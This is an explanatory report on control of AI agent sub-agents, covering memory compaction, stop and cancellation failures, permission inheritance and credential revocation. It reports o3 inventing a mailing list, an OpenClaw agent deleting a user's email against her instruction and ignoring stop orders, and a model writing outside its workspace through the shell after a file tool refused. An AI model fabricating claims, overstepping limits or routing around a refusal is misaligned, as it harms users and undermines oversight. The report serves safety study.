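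In May, a user might not have seen that there was a sub-agent to stop. OpenClaw's list of sub-agents no longer counted a run as active once it passed a certain age without a recorded end. This kept dead runs from cluttering the list, but presumably it could also have excluded a sub-agent that was still working on a very long job. OpenClaw now keeps counting a run of any age if it can confirm that something is still running it. Otherwise, it stops counting the run after two hours, or later if the run has a longer time limit.

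OpenClaw archives a finished sub-agent's session after about an hour. Until then, the parent can send the sub-agent another message, and OpenClaw restores the whole conversation, including anything copied from the parent at the start. If the researchers had returned to the joke-telling sub-agent half an hour later, the restored conversation should still have included the information about popcorn.

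Restarting OpenClaw isn't a reliable way to clear old instructions either, because sub-agents interrupted mid-job resume in their old sessions. OpenClaw first checks that the person who authorised the work still has the authority to do so, and otherwise doesn't continue the job. This is good protection against old access, but it doesn't check whether the instructions are still right.

### Two proposed remedies

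Cai and colleagues propose one remedy for inheriting too much and another for late corrections. They explain how each would have changed their test results, but don't report building either.

The first is a filter. The harness would divide the parent's memory into segments and give each a label, such as public, task-local or privileged. Each role would have a clearance, and a new sub-agent would get only the segments that its clearance covers:

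*m*(*b*) = { *s* ∈ *m*(*a*) : ℓ(*s*) ≤ ρ(*b*) }

Here *s* is a segment, ℓ(*s*) is its label, and ≤ means that the role ρ(*b*) has clearance for that label. The popcorn rule would have been labeled for the main agent's own task. The joke-teller's role wouldn't have had clearance for that label, so the joke-teller would have treated "popcorn" as an ordinary word.

This works only if the labels are right, and Cai and colleagues leave the labelling to future work. A person or program has to choose the label when the parent stores the text, before anyone knows which sub-agents will exist. A label that is too low lets the text reach sub-agents that shouldn't have it, while one that is too high leaves a sub-agent without something it needs, so it has to ask or guess.

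Labels based on sensitivity are good at keeping secrets from spreading, but a malicious instruction usually isn't a secret. It may come from a public web page, and a harness that labels it "public" would pass it to every sub-agent. To block it, the harness would also need labels that record whether the agent should follow instructions from that source. If a model chooses the labels, an attacker can also try to fool that model.

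The filter wouldn't have helped the invoice checker. Checking an invoice depends on whether the supplier has approval, so the filter would have let through the sentence about Harrow Paper.

The second remedy is a log that the parent shares with all its sub-agents. The harness can add entries to it but can't change old ones. Each entry gives a segment, the time, and whether the segment was updated or revoked. Before a sub-agent *b* acts on an item *c* that it inherited at *t*₀, it checks the log:

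valid(*c*, *b*, *t*₀) is true if the log has no entry (revoke, segment of *c*, *t*) with *t* > *t*₀.

When somebody removed ε from the parent, the parent would add a revocation to the log. This would invalidate the copies in all the parent's sub-agents, without anyone having to track them down. The log would also show investigators what changed and when.

The formula needs a small correction so that it counts updates as well as revocations. It includes only revocations, but Cai and colleagues also rely on it in the shared-file test, where the log would contain an update and no revocation.

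A bigger problem is that if the model has to do the checking, it may skip the check or ignore the result. Cai and colleagues suggest a stronger version in which the harness checks the log whenever an agent tries to write something, and refuses or delays the write if the agent is relying on old information. That would be more dependable, but the harness would have to identify which segments the agent had relied on, which isn't obvious when a model has read a hundred pages and produced one line.

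Paraphrased instructions are also hard to revoke. The invoice checker restated the parent's sentence in its own note, "Harrow Paper: approved, no check needed". Revoking the parent's sentence would leave this note in place unless the harness had recorded the note's source.

Somebody also has to make the entry in the log. Harrow's approval ran out on 31 December without anyone revoking it, so the log would have been empty on 2 January. An orphaned sub-agent could likewise check the log before every action and find nothing, because the parent that was supposed to write in it has stopped.

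More simply, OpenClaw users can already make a clean start the default for sub-agents with threads, or have the parent ask for one each time. If the popcorn rule was only in the conversation, a clean start would have kept it from the joke-teller. The parent then has to put whatever the sub-agent needs into the task message, which for history jokes takes one sentence.

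## Two incidents: a belief that stayed and an instruction that was lost

The joke-telling sub-agent kept a rule it had no use for. An agent can also lose a rule it needs, as a Meta researcher's OpenClaw agent apparently did in 2026, or keep a claim that was never true, as the agents in a project called the AI Village did in 2025. Neither incident involved a sub-agent created by a parent agent. The OpenClaw agent was its user's main agent, and people set up the Village agents as equals. But sub-agents also keep notes and run out of context space, so much the same could happen to them.

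### The mailing list that never existed

In the AI Village, a charity called AI Digest gives several AI agents a shared goal and lets the public watch. Each agent has its own computer, email account and memory, and they talk in a group chat. In May and June 2025, four agents were trying to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They got 23 people to a San Francisco park on 18 June.

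According to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, so it made an empty one named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, although several people repeatedly told them there was nothing to recover. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's helpdesk.

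The empty file probably made the mistake harder to correct. An agent that searches for a list and finds nothing may conclude there isn't one. If it instead finds an empty file with "Export-93" in its name, it can reasonably conclude that somebody lost 93 contacts. The file existed only because of o3's claim, but nothing in the file showed that.

The agents' memories also kept the claim going. *How the AI Village works* (Binksmith) describes the system as it was in 2026. After about 40 actions, an agent writes a note of what to remember. The harness adds the note to the agent's memory and starts a new session with that memory in the prompt. When the memory gets too long, the agent condenses it. The memory stays even when the agents get a new goal.

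The agents of 2025 wrote their own memories too, so one agent's claim in the chat could become a note in four separate memories. A correction from a human was just another chat message, and unless an agent wrote it down and removed the old note about the mailing list, its next session would start with that note and without the correction. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* records that one of the organisers explained a related mistake in a similar way. The agents believed they had lost responses to their sign-up form, and he told them that one of them had probably made it up "and then you all recorded it to your memory".

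In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky blames the agents' readiness to agree with each other and says every agent lost more than eight hours. AI Digest eventually removed o3 after it had made up similar things for months. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, had not done this by the end of 2025.

Tekofsky also warns that the Village is "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment". Nobody repeated those weeks without the file or without the memories, so their effect is plausible but not measured. The same agents also forgot things that were real. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made pictures for the story that the organisers thought were far better than the ones the agents used, but it failed to share most of them and then seemed to forget that they existed.

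### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that an OpenClaw agent had started deleting the email in her inbox (account reproduced in Willison, 2026). She had asked the agent to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on what she called her toy inbox. *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, in Windows Central, says it had worked there for weeks. But her real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, in which the harness summarises old text to make room in the context. Yue wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" during compaction.

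The agent announced that it would trash everything from before 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. Within about three minutes, Yue sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" from her phone. The agent carried on until she ran to her computer and shut down its processes. It later said it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake". Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reported that her post had close to 10 million views. Speakers discussed it on the main stage of Mobile World Congress, a technology conference in Barcelona.

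Compaction is a likely explanation for the first deletions, but the press reports rely on Yue's own diagnosis. Landymore reports in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* that when Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." If this were true, the instruction wouldn't have been lost. But the question reminded the agent of the instruction, and language models often agree with a user who is upset, so the answer is weak evidence.

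Yue had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's standing files. She said she might have missed one.

Compaction doesn't explain why the agent ignored three orders to stop, because Yue sent them after the agent had begun deleting emails. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". None of her messages contained only that word, so the harness may have treated them as ordinary chat.

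### How compaction works

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive* describes what the harness did in mid-2026 when a conversation approached the limit. For a model with a window of 200,000 tokens, the default settings work like this:

1. After each successful turn, the harness checks the size of the context. It keeps 20,000 tokens free, so it starts compaction once the context passes 180,000. It also starts if the model rejects a request as too long.
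2. A little before that point, the harness can run a hidden turn in which it tells the agent to save anything important to disk.
3. The harness sets aside the most recent messages, about 20,000 tokens of them.
4. A model writes a summary of everything older.
5. The harness saves the summary. From then on, the model sees the summary and the recent messages in place of the whole conversation.

At the next compaction, the model summarises the old summary along with the newer messages. The full conversation normally stays on disk, but it is no longer in the model's context.

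Yue's instruction presumably came before the agent had read most of the inbox. By the time the context filled up, the instruction would have been among the older messages, so it could survive only if the summary included it. The toy inbox was presumably too small to trigger compaction. If so, weeks of successful tests showed only that the agent obeyed the instruction while it was still in the context.

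### A repeat of the inbox case

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, built an experiment around Yue's report. They gave an agent tools to list, read and delete emails, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, using a summary prompt that the researchers chose to match the incident. A scripted message then told the agent to continue, without approving any deletions. They ran 100 sessions:

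| Stage | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule repeated | 13 of 100 |

The rule survived in 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that had lost the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 that had kept it (8%). This is good evidence that compaction can cause what Yue described. It also shows that an agent can lose a rule without breaking it, as happened in 47 sessions, and can break a rule that is still in its context.

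Repeating the rule reduced the deletions by more than half but didn't stop them. One reason may be that the summary can change the task as well as drop the rule. In a session that Wang and colleagues describe, the agent's job was to suggest deletions, but after compaction the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails.

### Which instructions go missing

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues added 15 rules to long conversations of three kinds (ordinary chat, agents using tools, and web research), compacted the conversations and checked whether each rule was still there. On average, only 17% of the rules survived. Survival was better in shorter conversations, reaching about 90% in one set at 10,000 tokens. Calling the rule important also helped, but with one summariser it raised survival only from 24% to 38%.

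The figure of 17% is probably too gloomy for an ordinary user. Most of the summarisers were small or open models, and the added rules often had little to do with the conversations around them. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, looked at 44 real programming sessions in Claude Code and found 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. The losses were very uneven, though:

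| Kind of instruction | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6% |
| How to do the work | 36% |
| What not to do or touch | 37% |

"Don't action until I tell you to" belongs with the instructions that summaries lose most often.

Repeated compaction makes the losses worse, because once a rule is missing from one summary, the next summary has no source for it. Salle and colleagues asked agents to rebuild an existing program and put three rules against cheating in the first message: write something original, don't copy the existing program and don't use the internet. Although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, the summaries were missing an average of 0.92 of the three rules after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth.

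Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. Both models are old, and Salle and colleagues suggest that newer ones may write better summaries.

The agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, and Salle and colleagues didn't find that lost rules caused the cheating. They point out that an agent already breaking a rule may have little reason to repeat it in a summary.

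More frequent compaction hardly changed the scores of the two models with the largest context windows, so a developer who looked only at the finished work could miss that the rules were gone. Salle and colleagues think the rules are lost because a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue. An agent can often recover its goal and progress from its own files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

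Both incidents could have happened because the agents kept the information that was useful for the next step, whether or not the information was true or the step was permitted. The Village agents needed people to invite, so a list of 93 contacts was worth writing down. Yue's agent needed to know that it was clearing out an inbox, but it could do that without knowing that it had to wait for her.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to keep rules out of the summary. A small second model reads only the user's messages and copies any lasting rule into a list, which the harness attaches to each summary. More than 90% of the rules survived this way. On questions with two possible answers, the proportion of answers that followed the rule rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. But the list only grows, so a rule the user has withdrawn could stay on it.

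### When stored experience is wrong or out of date

Memory that outlasts a session can mislead an agent even if no rule is missing. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) studied agents that save records of their past tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples. Such an agent tends to follow the example it retrieves. This is useful when the example is right, but the agent can also repeat a wrong example's error on the new task, and may then save that result as another example. The study proposes deleting records that agents seldom retrieve or that have led to poor results.

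*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which an agent derives a general rule from its records, acts on it, and then derives new rules from the results. An error can therefore return even after the first faulty rule is deleted. The paper's alternative is to save only what happened and work out fresh guidance for each task. Of the memory designs compared, this one had the highest overall success rate on new tasks and the lowest average cost in model calls, even though it repeats work.

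A record of events might have helped the Village agents too. If they had recorded "o3 mentioned a list of 93 people" instead of "we have a list of 93 people", they would have known whose claim to check.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of this research, reports an experiment in which earlier facts later reversed. After the reversal, agents whose memory could only gain entries did worse than agents with no memory. Withdrawing the contradicted entries kept the agents with memory accurate.

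In another experiment in the review, agents condensed their notes. In 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model, a claim survived but the limits on its use were lost. The invented invoice checker's note about Harrow Paper had the same fault. In the experiment, labelling each memory with its source's level of authority eliminated the unauthorised actions that this loss caused.

### What carries over to sub-agents

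A sub-agent that does one short job rarely fills its context, so it may never go through compaction. This is a reason to keep sub-agents short-lived. A sub-agent that holds a continuing conversation, or that its parent resumes many times, is in much the same position as Yue's agent.

In the harness that Salle and colleagues used, the model gets its system prompt again after each compaction, together with the summary. A sub-agent's role therefore survives in full if it is in the system prompt, while a limit in the task message survives only if the summary includes it. Suppose a parent gives a sub-agent the role of maintaining a database and writes in the task message, "Report problems, but don't fix anything yet." After a long session, the sub-agent could still have its role and all its tools, but not the instruction to wait.

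The parent could put the limit in the role instead, though a model can still disobey its role. Permissions are more dependable. If Yue's agent had been able to read email but not delete it, she would have lost no email, whatever was in the summary.

Short lifetimes don't help if the mistake is in the parent's memory. A parent with a note about 93 contacts could send one new sub-agent after another to look for them. Most of these sub-agents wouldn't see the conversation where the claim began, so they would have even less reason to doubt it than the Village agents had.

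A parent can also fail to pass on a rule that it has saved. After the deletions, Yue's agent wrote into its memory file, MEMORY.md, that it must get approval before acting. Tom's Hardware points out that rules in this file survive compaction. But OpenClaw doesn't give MEMORY.md to sub-agents. If Yue's agent later created one to tidy the inbox, the sub-agent would learn about the rule only if the parent included it in the task message.

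## Three coding agents tested: stopping tasks and inheriting permissions

Summer Yue's messages didn't stop her agent, so she ended its processes by hand. A harness's stop command should be more dependable than a chat message, because it doesn't depend on how the model responds. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in three coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI (the command-line version of OpenAI's Codex) and Google's Gemini CLI. Codex CLI stopped the task. Claude Code reported stopping a task that was still running, and Gemini CLI gave the agent no tool for stopping one.

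The tests are part of a larger comparison between agents and operating systems. Agents now start processes, manage files and save their state, as operating systems do. Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and found no counterpart in agents for 65 of them, mostly protections. They based most of their verdicts on documentation and designs, but they tested 25 mechanisms in experiments, including those for stopping tasks, passing on permissions and resuming sessions.

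### How the tests worked

Each run began in an isolated container with no internet access and nothing left over from earlier runs. The researchers fixed the versions at Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0. They gave each task on the command line, with nobody to answer questions, and tried three permission modes: the default, one for file edits, and a "bypass" mode that skips approvals. All three agents used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, so that differences between them would come from the harness. But people normally run Claude Code with a Claude model, so it may make different choices for them.

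In scripted runs, a script replaced the model and made the tool calls, so these runs show what the harness allows regardless of what a model might do. In the other runs, the model made its own decisions.

Scripted runs and runs with a real model can give very different results. In one test, something else changed a file after the agent had read it but before the agent wrote to it. In scripted runs, the agent's write destroyed the other change unless it used Claude Code's own file-writing tool, which detected that the file was different. With a real model, the other change survived in all 99 valid runs because the model read the file again or only added to the end.

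The researchers judged each result by inspecting the container's processes and files rather than relying on the agent's report. This mattered because one tool printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had refused to run.

They repeated each real-model test five times. If something happens in all *n* of *n* runs, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval (a standard range for the true rate) is

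*n* / (*n* + 1.96²).

For five runs this is 5 / 8.84, or 0.57, so a behaviour seen in all five might really happen only 57% of the time. At that rate, it would still appear in all five runs in about 6% of such tests. Li and colleagues therefore claim only that they saw no exception in five runs.

The stopping and inheritance tests used scripts that make the same calls every time, so repeating a test mainly checks that the harness is consistent.

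### Why a stopped task can keep running

To run a command, a harness often starts a shell, the program that carries out typed commands, and the shell then starts the command as a separate process. The harness's task number may refer only to the shell, which Li and colleagues call a wrapper. Suppose a sub-agent starts uploading a folder in the background:

1. The harness starts a shell, which the operating system numbers 4100. The harness lists it as task 7.
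2. The shell starts the upload program, process 4101.
3. The parent agent asks the harness to stop task 7.
4. The harness ends process 4100 and takes task 7 off its list.
5. The operating system puts process 4101 under "init", the process that adopts others whose parents have ended. The upload continues.

In all five Claude Code runs, the TaskStop tool reported success and removed the task from the list, but the process kept running under init. An agent that checked the list afterwards would not see that the process was still running.

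Codex CLI instead sends Ctrl-C to the task's terminal session. This normally interrupts the command as well as the shell, and it worked in all five runs. Gemini CLI can list background processes, but it gives the process IDs of the wrapper shells, so an agent that tried to end a process with a typed command could make the same mistake as Claude Code.

These tasks were commands, not sub-agents. But sub-agents run commands too, and stopping a sub-agent is little use if its upload continues. Similarly, OpenClaw's "/stop" doesn't stop commands that a sub-agent deliberately puts in the background. In the researchers' cleanup test, Claude Code and Gemini CLI also left background processes behind, while Codex CLI removed them.

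Claude Code is running more commands in the background. Since 3 November 2026, sending a message to a running background sub-agent has moved its current command to the background, so that the sub-agent sees the message sooner. Since 4 November, background sub-agents on every provider have also moved any shell command to the background after three minutes, because Anthropic wanted to keep the saved copy of the sub-agent's prompt from expiring during a long command. Both changes are reasonable, but they leave more commands running that somebody may later need to stop.

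Li and colleagues say they have notified the vendors, but report no replies. On 9 November Anthropic changed TaskStop, but only to shorten the message Claude sees when the stopped command is very long, which does not affect the process itself.

To fix this, the researchers propose that a task number cover a process and all its descendants, and that the harness verify that a stop has worked. They also want a stop signal with a grace period, so that a program could, for example, finish writing a file before the harness ends it.

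### Cancelling a run in six agent frameworks

Many developers build their own agents with a framework, a library that supplies the agent's loop, tools and approval steps. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks and found that actions could still take effect after a run was cancelled, though for a different reason than in Claude Code.

Khan's main tests used no model. Each was a very small program with one harmless action, and Khan recorded when the action took place. The rule for a cancellation or a time limit was that nothing more from the run may take effect once the caller learns of the stop. An action takes effect when the tool can no longer take it back, such as when it hands over an email for delivery.

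| Framework | Did a cancelled tool still act? | Did a tool still act after its time limit? |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes, on a separate thread | No; it refuses time limits for tools it can't interrupt |
| CrewAI | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes, and the caller had to wait for it |
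| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes |

In the first five frameworks, cancelling a run made the framework stop waiting for the tool's result, but the tool kept running in its thread, a line of work that runs alongside the rest of the program. When Khan wrote the same tool in an asynchronous style, in which it repeatedly gives control back to the framework, it stopped properly in LangGraph, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's. In LangGraph.js it carried on even then, because JavaScript can't interrupt that kind of work. Whether a stop succeeds can therefore depend on how somebody wrote the tool, which the person stopping the run can't see.

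The time-limit results are less comparable because Khan set the limit from outside for LangGraph and Microsoft's framework, which had no time limit of their own for a run.

Khan also found 13 public reports of stop controls failing. In one, part of a LangGraph workflow didn't respond to a cancellation. In another, a LlamaIndex task ran to the end after a cancellation or time limit. Other users made less precise complaints, including that cancellations didn't reach the deepest active agent, which is how the problem would appear in a chain of sub-agents. The reports show that these failures happen outside a laboratory, but not how often.

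A pause for approval is another kind of stop, and it failed in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action. The pause held up only the branch of work that had asked for it. An action in a parallel branch could go ahead while the person was still deciding, so saying no came too late. (CrewAI only offers a review after the action.)

Khan then tried this in LangGraph with real models, on three tasks chosen because they tended to cause the problem. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate depended on the model, with 133 of 300 runs for GPT-4o and zero of 300 for a DeepSeek model. The problem occurred whenever the model requested the sensitive action and a harmless lookup in the same turn.

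On customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, neither model tested requested a sensitive action and a lookup in the same batch. GPT-4o requested two or more sensitive actions together in 9 of its 52 batches that contained any. The flaw may therefore be rare in ordinary use, but only because of how these models tend to group actions, and both models are now old. Khan didn't test sub-agents. A parent with several sub-agents working at once is set up in much the same way, so a developer shouldn't assume that a pause in one also pauses the others.

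By July 2026, LangGraph's developers had fixed several related bugs, but their own request for a proper pause across several approvals was still open. Khan describes the behaviour as a mismatch between what the controls appear to do and what they actually do, and leaves the developers to decide whether it is a bug.

### Blocking the action instead of finding the process

Khan's remedy doesn't require anyone to track down the leftover process. It is a separate program called SoundGate, and each tool must ask it before doing anything with an outside effect. The request names the run and the action, and SoundGate goes through these checks in order:

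1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If SoundGate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

A forgotten thread can keep working, but the first check blocks it when it tries to send its email. Khan also found that when LangGraph resumes after an approval, it can repeat an action it carried out before the pause. The second check deals with this fault.

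SoundGate blocked every failure that Khan had measured, in all six frameworks. With it in place, no action got through during the pause in any of the 1,200 real-model runs. In 20 customer-service conversations, it also released all 20 legitimate changes the agent requested, typically delaying each by about a millisecond.

All of this depends on every tool getting SoundGate's approval before it acts. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to SoundGate, that tool can still act after a cancellation. The shell is the hardest case for a programming agent, because a single command can change a file or contact a server without using any other tool. Khan also tested Linux restrictions that prevent a tool's process from acting except through SoundGate, so that a forgotten tool produces an error instead of acting unnoticed. SoundGate can't undo an action it has already released, and if it breaks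 down, all tool actions have to wait.

SoundGate cancels by run, so a developer using it with sub-agents would also have to decide what counts as a run. A sub-agent with its own run name could carry on after someone cancelled its parent's run. Giving the parent and all its sub-agents the same run name would solve this, but then nobody could cancel a single sub-agent without cancelling them all.

### Sub-agents can write wherever their parents can

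A leftover process or sub-agent matters more if it can do a lot. Li and colleagues tested whether a sub-agent could write a file outside the workspace, the folder where an agent is meant to work. They ran the test five times for each of the three agents in each of the three permission modes. In all 45 runs, the sub-agent's ability to write outside the workspace matched its parent's.

Reassuringly, a parent confined to its workspace couldn't get around the limit by creating a sub-agent. But creating a sub-agent didn't reduce access either. In bypass mode, a sub-agent whose only job was to summarise one document could change files anywhere its parent could. The test was about permission modes, so it doesn't contradict the advice to give a role fewer tools.

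A model can use Gemini CLI's shell, like Claude Code's Bash tool, to get around limits on other tools. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the workspace even in bypass mode, but its shell had no such limit. In all five real-model runs, the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. The researchers had asked it to write the file but had given it no malicious instructions.

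On 30 October Anthropic added a setting that makes Claude Code's three file-writing tools refuse paths outside the working folders in every permission mode. The announcement doesn't mention the shell, so the setting may not stop shell commands. In Codex CLI's default and edits modes, the operating system enforces the limit, which is a better method. In bypass mode, all three agents could write outside the workspace through the shell.

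A process that outlasts its task also keeps the access of the user who started it. It may hold keys for outside services, which programs often receive through environment variables, settings that the operating system gives a process when it starts. Li and colleagues found that in all three agents, a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user. When they asked the model to read a secret this way, it printed the secret in all five Codex CLI runs and four of the five Claude Code runs. In Gemini CLI, it masked the secret every time. If stopping a task leaves a process running, a later agent might therefore be able to read that process's key, and the key could still work.

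### What comes back in the next session

Ending every process wouldn't delete the notes an agent has saved. In scripted runs, Li and colleagues had each agent save a note in its project or user memory file. All three harnesses loaded the note as instructions in the next session, and a note in the user file was loaded in every project. A note from one project could therefore mislead an agent in another, as with the invented code reviewer, in Codex CLI and Gemini CLI also.

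Deleting the note left its text in the transcript of the earlier session, so resuming that session would probably bring it back into the agent's context. Li and colleagues point out that summaries and search indexes can also hold copies, which makes it unclear what counts as deleting a note.

In all 15 real-model runs, a web page the agent had fetched was also still in the transcript after the task. The first version of this test wrongly showed no leftover pages because two of the agents had used a fetching tool that refused the test address, so they fetched no page.

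A resumed agent gets the fetched page back, including any false claims or malicious instructions in it. Li and colleagues suggest giving fetched content an owner, a size limit and an expiry date, and clearing it after use.

In all three runs, resuming a session restored its content but not its permission mode, though the researchers had expected both to return. This is a sensible default, because someone who used bypass mode for one risky job won't get it back unless they ask for it. However, someone who chose a stricter mode also has to choose it again. In Claude Code, "always allow" answers are separate from the mode and do carry over.

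An agent may also be able to change its permissions for later sessions. In bypass mode, all three agents could write to their own settings files, and Gemini CLI could also do so in edits mode. The researchers showed only that the agents could change the files, not that the harness would follow the new settings.

Claude Code restored the scheduled task, as Anthropic's documentation says it should, but the task didn't start within the 200 seconds the researchers waited. They recommend that a harness ask the user again before restoring a schedule.

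Anthropic has since changed the default for one kind of repeating job, the loop in which Claude decides when to run next. Claude Code used to schedule another run even if Claude finished a turn without setting a time for it. As of 6 November, the loop ends in that case unless the user turns the old behaviour back on.

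## Withdrawing access from a chain of delegated agents

A harness can stop an agent completely and still leave its access in place, because outside services can't detect that the agent has stopped. By then the agent may also have given credentials to sub-agents or queued a job.

Stopping an agent can trigger a new task. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a program that receives a regular signal from the agent and starts a task when the signal stops. The paper recommends recording all the work each agent starts or delegates, along with the permissions that work relies on, and disabling any such task before stopping the agent.

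After an agent's access is revoked, other services may still have the agent registered and trust it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from deprovisioning, which permanently removes its identity and all its access rights.

### The Drift token theft

In August 2025, attackers used stolen access tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Drift's owner, Salesloft, held tokens that gave it standing access to its customers' Salesforce accounts, which contained their sales records. According to Google's Threat Intelligence Group, the attackers used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August, and searched the copied data for passwords and keys to other services.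 On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens.

The attackers had valid tokens, which worked whether or not Drift was talking to anyone. The chat agent didn't misbehave, and the theft didn't involve a spawned sub-agent, but an old sub-agent's credential would be just as useful to a thief. Revoking the tokens couldn't bring back the data or cancel any other keys the attackers had found in it. The owners of those keys had to replace them separately.

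### An invented example: a revocation at 10:10

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials that carry their own limits, so an agent can pass on a narrower version. Suppose that at 10:00 a user gives a parent agent such a credential for the company's accounting system, valid until 11:00. The parent passes narrower credentials with the same expiry time to two sub-agents. One can only read invoices. The other can also mark them as paid, and at 10:05 it queues a job to mark them at 10:40. At 10:10 the user notices a mistake in the task and revokes the parent's credential.

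If the accounting system checks only each credential's signature, limits and expiry time, the revocation at 10:10 has no effect. The signature proves that the issuer made the credential, but the revocation is recorded only in the issuer's records, which the accounting system doesn't check. All three agents can keep using their credentials until 11:00, so the job still runs at 10:40. IETF's *Revocation Statement* (2026), a draft from an internet standards body, proposes signed revocation notices that a service can check by itself. It acknowledges that a service checking offline can't be sure it has received every notice.

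If the accounting system instead checks every call with the issuer, it refuses the parent's next call after the revocation. The sub-agents lose access only if the issuer has recorded that their credentials came from the parent's and revokes them too. This is called cascading revocation, and the usual source for it is *Revocations—A Classification* by Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001).

Even a cascading revocation may not stop the job. If the queue presents the sub-agent's credential at 10:40, the accounting system will refuse it. But a queue may check the credential only when it accepts a job, then run the job later under its own account. In that case, the queue last checked the credential at 10:05, before the revocation.

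If credentials last five minutes, the accounting system can go back to checking only signatures and expiry times. The agents have to keep getting new credentials, and the issuer stops providing them at 10:10, though one issued seconds earlier will work until almost 10:15. The job's original credential will have expired by 10:40, so something must be able to request another. If the queue or the sub-agent can always get a new credential, it effectively has long-lived access, which the user must also be able to revoke.

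| How the accounting system checks | When the agents lose access | The job at 10:40 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature only | 11:00 | Runs |
| Issuer at every call, no cascade | Parent at 10:10, sub-agents at 11:00 | Runs |
| Issuer at every call, with a cascade | 10:10 | Refused, unless the queue uses its own account |
| Five-minute credentials, with renewal refused to all three | By 10:15 | Refused, unless the queue uses its own account |

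Checking with the issuer on every call is the safest of these methods, but it gives the issuer the most work. If each of the three agents makes one call a second, the issuer has to answer 10,800 checks an hour, while with five-minute credentials it would only have to issue 36 credentials an hour. If the issuer breaks down, the accounting system must either refuse every call or stop checking.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a simple formula for how many calls an agent might still make after a revocation:

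*v* × (*TTL* + *δ*)

Here *v* is the number of calls per second, *TTL* is how long a credential or a saved check stays valid, and *δ* is how long notice of the revocation takes to arrive. With five-minute credentials and no delay, an agent making one call a second could make 300 more calls after revocation. With the signature-only method, it could make 3,000 in the 50 minutes before 11:00.

### When is an approval really finished?

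With any of these methods, the user still doesn't know at 10:15 whether a job is waiting to run. The parent may have confirmed the cancellation, its process may have ended and the issuer may have revoked its token, while the job is still in the queue. Zhu and Wang (2026) start from a case like this in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. They point out that MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools, and A2A, a standard for passing tasks between agents, treat cancellation as a request and don't guarantee that the work has stopped.

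They call the original source of authority a root, and each version of it an epoch. In the example, the root is the user's approval at 10:00. A carrier is anything that can hold, pass on or use this authority, such as a process, a credential, a queued message or a timer. A sink is a place where an action takes effect, such as the part of the accounting system that marks an invoice as paid.

To revoke the approval, the issuer makes a permanent record called a cut, *c*, which retires the current version. Each sink *p* then sets up a fence, *b*ₚ(*c*), and from that moment refuses any action that relies on the old version. Zhu and Wang say that the system has reached root-scoped quiescence when four things are true:

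- Every sink on an agreed list has learned of the cut and set up its fence.
- Any action *k* that a sink accepted under the old version came before its fence, *k* ≺ₚ *b*ₚ(*c*), and the sink has accounted for it. (The sign ≺ₚ means "earlier in the records of *p*".) Actions already fully settled before the cut don't need a new account.
- Every carrier has ended, can have no further effect beyond what a sink has already accepted, or continues under another valid approval.
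- Every message sent under the old version has a recorded outcome.

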